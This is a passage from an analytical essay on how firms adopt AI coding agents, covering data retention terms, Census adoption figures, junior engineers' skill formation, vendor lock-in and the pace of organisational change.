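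Large firms also have more people who can block a new tool, while a start-up with no lawyer on staff might adopt one without reading its data retention terms. Anthropic requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their data for at least 30 days, and up to two years for flagged content. Microsoft limited its employees' use of the model in June because of those terms, according to *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026).

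The cost of delay grows with the size of the firm, though. Suppose an agent is worth $500 a month per engineer after costs. Six months of security and legal approval then costs a ten-person start-up $30,000 and a firm with 5,000 engineers $15 million. If the large firm fears a $500 million data breach, the review has to cut the chance of one by three percentage points to be worth the wait, and few reviews can do that. The firm would often do better to approve the agent within weeks for code that touches no customer data and spend the six months reviewing its use on the rest.

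The Census Bureau, which has the broadest figures on American businesses, found in its latest survey that 25.0% had used AI in at least one business function in the previous two weeks, up 0.4 percentage points (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Lichtenberg writes that "another" 28.2% expect to use AI within six months, but the Bureau normally includes current users in that figure, so the expected rise is probably about three points.

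AI use generally rises with firm size. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages six surveys up to early October and reports AI use at 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees, 27.9% of those with 50 to 99, and 21.1% of those with five to nine. The rate for firms with one to four employees was slightly higher than for those with five to nine, at 23.3%. The large firms' lead doesn't contradict LeadDev's results, because a firm with 300 employees counts as a user if any one department uses AI, while LeadDev asked how much of the code AI helped to write.

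The survey figures are hard to compare over time because the wording has changed. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that AI use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, but the Bureau was then asking only about AI used in producing goods or services. When it broadened the question in November 2025, the figure jumped to about 18%. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the questionnaire has used the term "Super Intelligence", and nobody knows yet whether that changes the answers.

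The survey also provides little information about software. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI last winter and that 41% of those, or about 7% of all firms, used it in IT. Most firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most commonly sales and marketing. Most American businesses either haven't yet had to decide whether to delegate software work to AI or leave that decision to their software vendors.

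### The workforce as an investment

Delegating coding to AI also changes how a firm's engineers learn, and the firm may not see the effects for years. In a randomised trial for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library by completing tasks with it, and allowed only some of them to use an AI assistant. Those with access finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a quiz straight afterwards they averaged 50%, against 67% for those who had worked by hand, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors.

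Scores seemed to depend a good deal on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write everything generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas or the code it had written scored 65% or more. Participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious people who would have learned more anyway. The trial was also small, lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant, not an agent. Still, the skill that suffered most was the one needed to review code.

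Junior engineers have the most to learn and, in the Microsoft figures, also have the largest gain in pull requests. A new engineer with an agent can therefore look productive while learning little. Some senior engineers Microsoft surveyed worried about this, and one doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", could use the tools as well as people who can judge the result.

Fewer young people may get the chance to work in tech. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment among young tech workers has risen above the rate for tech workers overall. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Stanford study from August, which estimated that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below where it would otherwise have been. That figure covers many jobs besides programming, and the slowdown in coding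 jobs began before AI agents were widely used.

Tabarrok cites Census data from last winter in which 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment over six months. The rest were split about evenly between more staff and fewer. Chen and Stratton also found no significant change at firms that adopted agents. But a firm can keep the same headcount while replacing a departing junior with a senior, and layoff counts don't include unfilled vacancies.

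Firms that don't train juniors can run short of senior engineers years later. If a firm has 40 senior engineers and 8% leave each year, about 17 are left after ten years. Most of the people who could replace the other 23 are students or juniors today, and each firm would rather another firm trained them. Suppose a junior's first two years cost $100,000 more than their work is worth, and half leave once trained. The firm then spends $200,000 for each one it keeps. If hiring a trained engineer from a competitor costs $60,000 in fees and extra pay, that is cheaper than training one. But if every firm does this, no one trains new engineers, and eventually there are none to hire.

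Many engineers would reply that skills have always changed. Few programmers today can write the machine instructions that earlier programmers wrote by hand, and software hasn't suffered. Frequent AI users interviewed by Miller and colleagues thought the skills to build were writing good instructions and knowing when to use AI. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI finds that new hires make the team faster within two weeks because the rules are all written down.

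The comparison with machine code has limits. A compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, does the same thing every time, and programmers almost never need to check its output, but they do need to check an agent's. If agents become as dependable as compilers, engineers can do without the skill of spotting a wrong answer. Until then they need it to direct agents, and a firm can't count on them to notice when they lose it. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of logs from 400 developers who used AI with those of 400 who didn't. The AI users wrote and deleted much more code and switched between tasks more often, yet developers in an accompanying survey thought little had changed except their productivity.

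A firm can act on Shen and Tamkin's result cheaply by having juniors explain an agent's change before they merge it, or fix some faults by hand. Two hours of this a week at $50 an hour comes to about $5,000 a year per junior, which is small compared with the cost of poaching.

### Dependence on a supplier

An organisation that builds its habits around one vendor's agent can lose access to that agent at short notice. Soon after the period covered by the rollout study, Microsoft told most of its engineers with Claude Code that their licences would end in about a month and that they should move to Copilot CLI. Microsoft made this decision itself, but its engineers had no more say in it than if Anthropic had cut them off.

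The study gives some support for that choice. Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 24.9% more pull requests in the weeks they used it, compared with 11.4% for those who used only Claude Code. This surprised the researchers, because developers elsewhere tended to prefer Claude Code. They suggest that people may use the two tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI suits Microsoft's own systems better. The engineers didn't necessarily lose access to Claude models, since Copilot also offers them.

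Meta has made a similar move, which most firms cannot do because they have no tool of their own. According to a report cited in Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*, the number of Meta employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 to 30,000 in 2026 as the company steered them to its own tools, and Microsoft cut its planned $1 billion of spending on Anthropic's technology by a third.

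Terms can change even when the price doesn't. In November Microsoft began limiting Copilot Chat for users without a paid Copilot licence. *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026) reports that the thresholds can vary through the day, and that customers' administrators can neither see nor adjust them. Copilot Chat is a chat tool, but a firm whose agents merge changes overnight would find it hard to plan around similar limits.

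A firm can budget for the risk of being forced to switch vendors. If a switch takes each of 200 engineers a week, at $100 an hour it costs $800,000. If the firm thinks there is a one-in-five chance of this each year, the expected cost is $160,000 a year, or about $67 per engineer per month. A firm that spends $1,000 a month on tokens for each engineer should include that in its budget, but it is no reason to hold back from adoption. Tests, rules and documents kept in the repository in plain form will work with another vendor's agent, which shortens the switch.

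Firms that want to depend less on a model's maker usually choose open models, which they can keep running whatever the maker decides. Many of the best are Chinese, which carries a political risk. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives called American firms' growing use of Chinese open models a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). In their report, the chairs urge the government to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years. The report has no legal force, but it names the maker of Cursor among the firms adopting such models, so a contractor could be relying on one through a tool it bought from an American company. Firms that sell to the government should ask their suppliers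 now which models their tools use.

### Whether organisations or models set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast AI has its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology's abilities. They call the technology transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones. In software, writing a function to pass a test has a checkable answer, while deciding whether the tax number should be compulsory is open-ended.

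Much of the evidence on software supports Miller and colleagues, who point out that Henry Ford rebuilt the factory around the assembly line instead of asking each worker to find a faster way to build a car. Few software companies have attempted anything comparable. Within Microsoft, engineers who all got access to the same tool on the same day took it up at very different rates. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, 69% said their firms used AI, yet nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

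There is also a good case against the view that organisations hold adoption back. Coding agents were drafting more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests within two years of coming into wide use, which is extremely fast. American businesses' use of AI is 2.3 points higher than they predicted six months earlier. Better models have also raised output without any reorganisation, as when early Claude Code users made more commits after Opus 4.5 arrived. A model that could reliably review its own work would remove the human review stage that firms are now struggling to reorganise.

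These replies are strongest on code and weakest on finished work, where the gains across whole firms remain too small to measure. So Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are probably right about established companies for the next year or two. Over a longer period, a slow firm's own pace may matter less than its competitors' pace. A start-up with no old systems or approval committee can build its organisation around agents from the first day. Few incumbents seem to have felt that threat so far, judging by the many new apps that brought no extra users.
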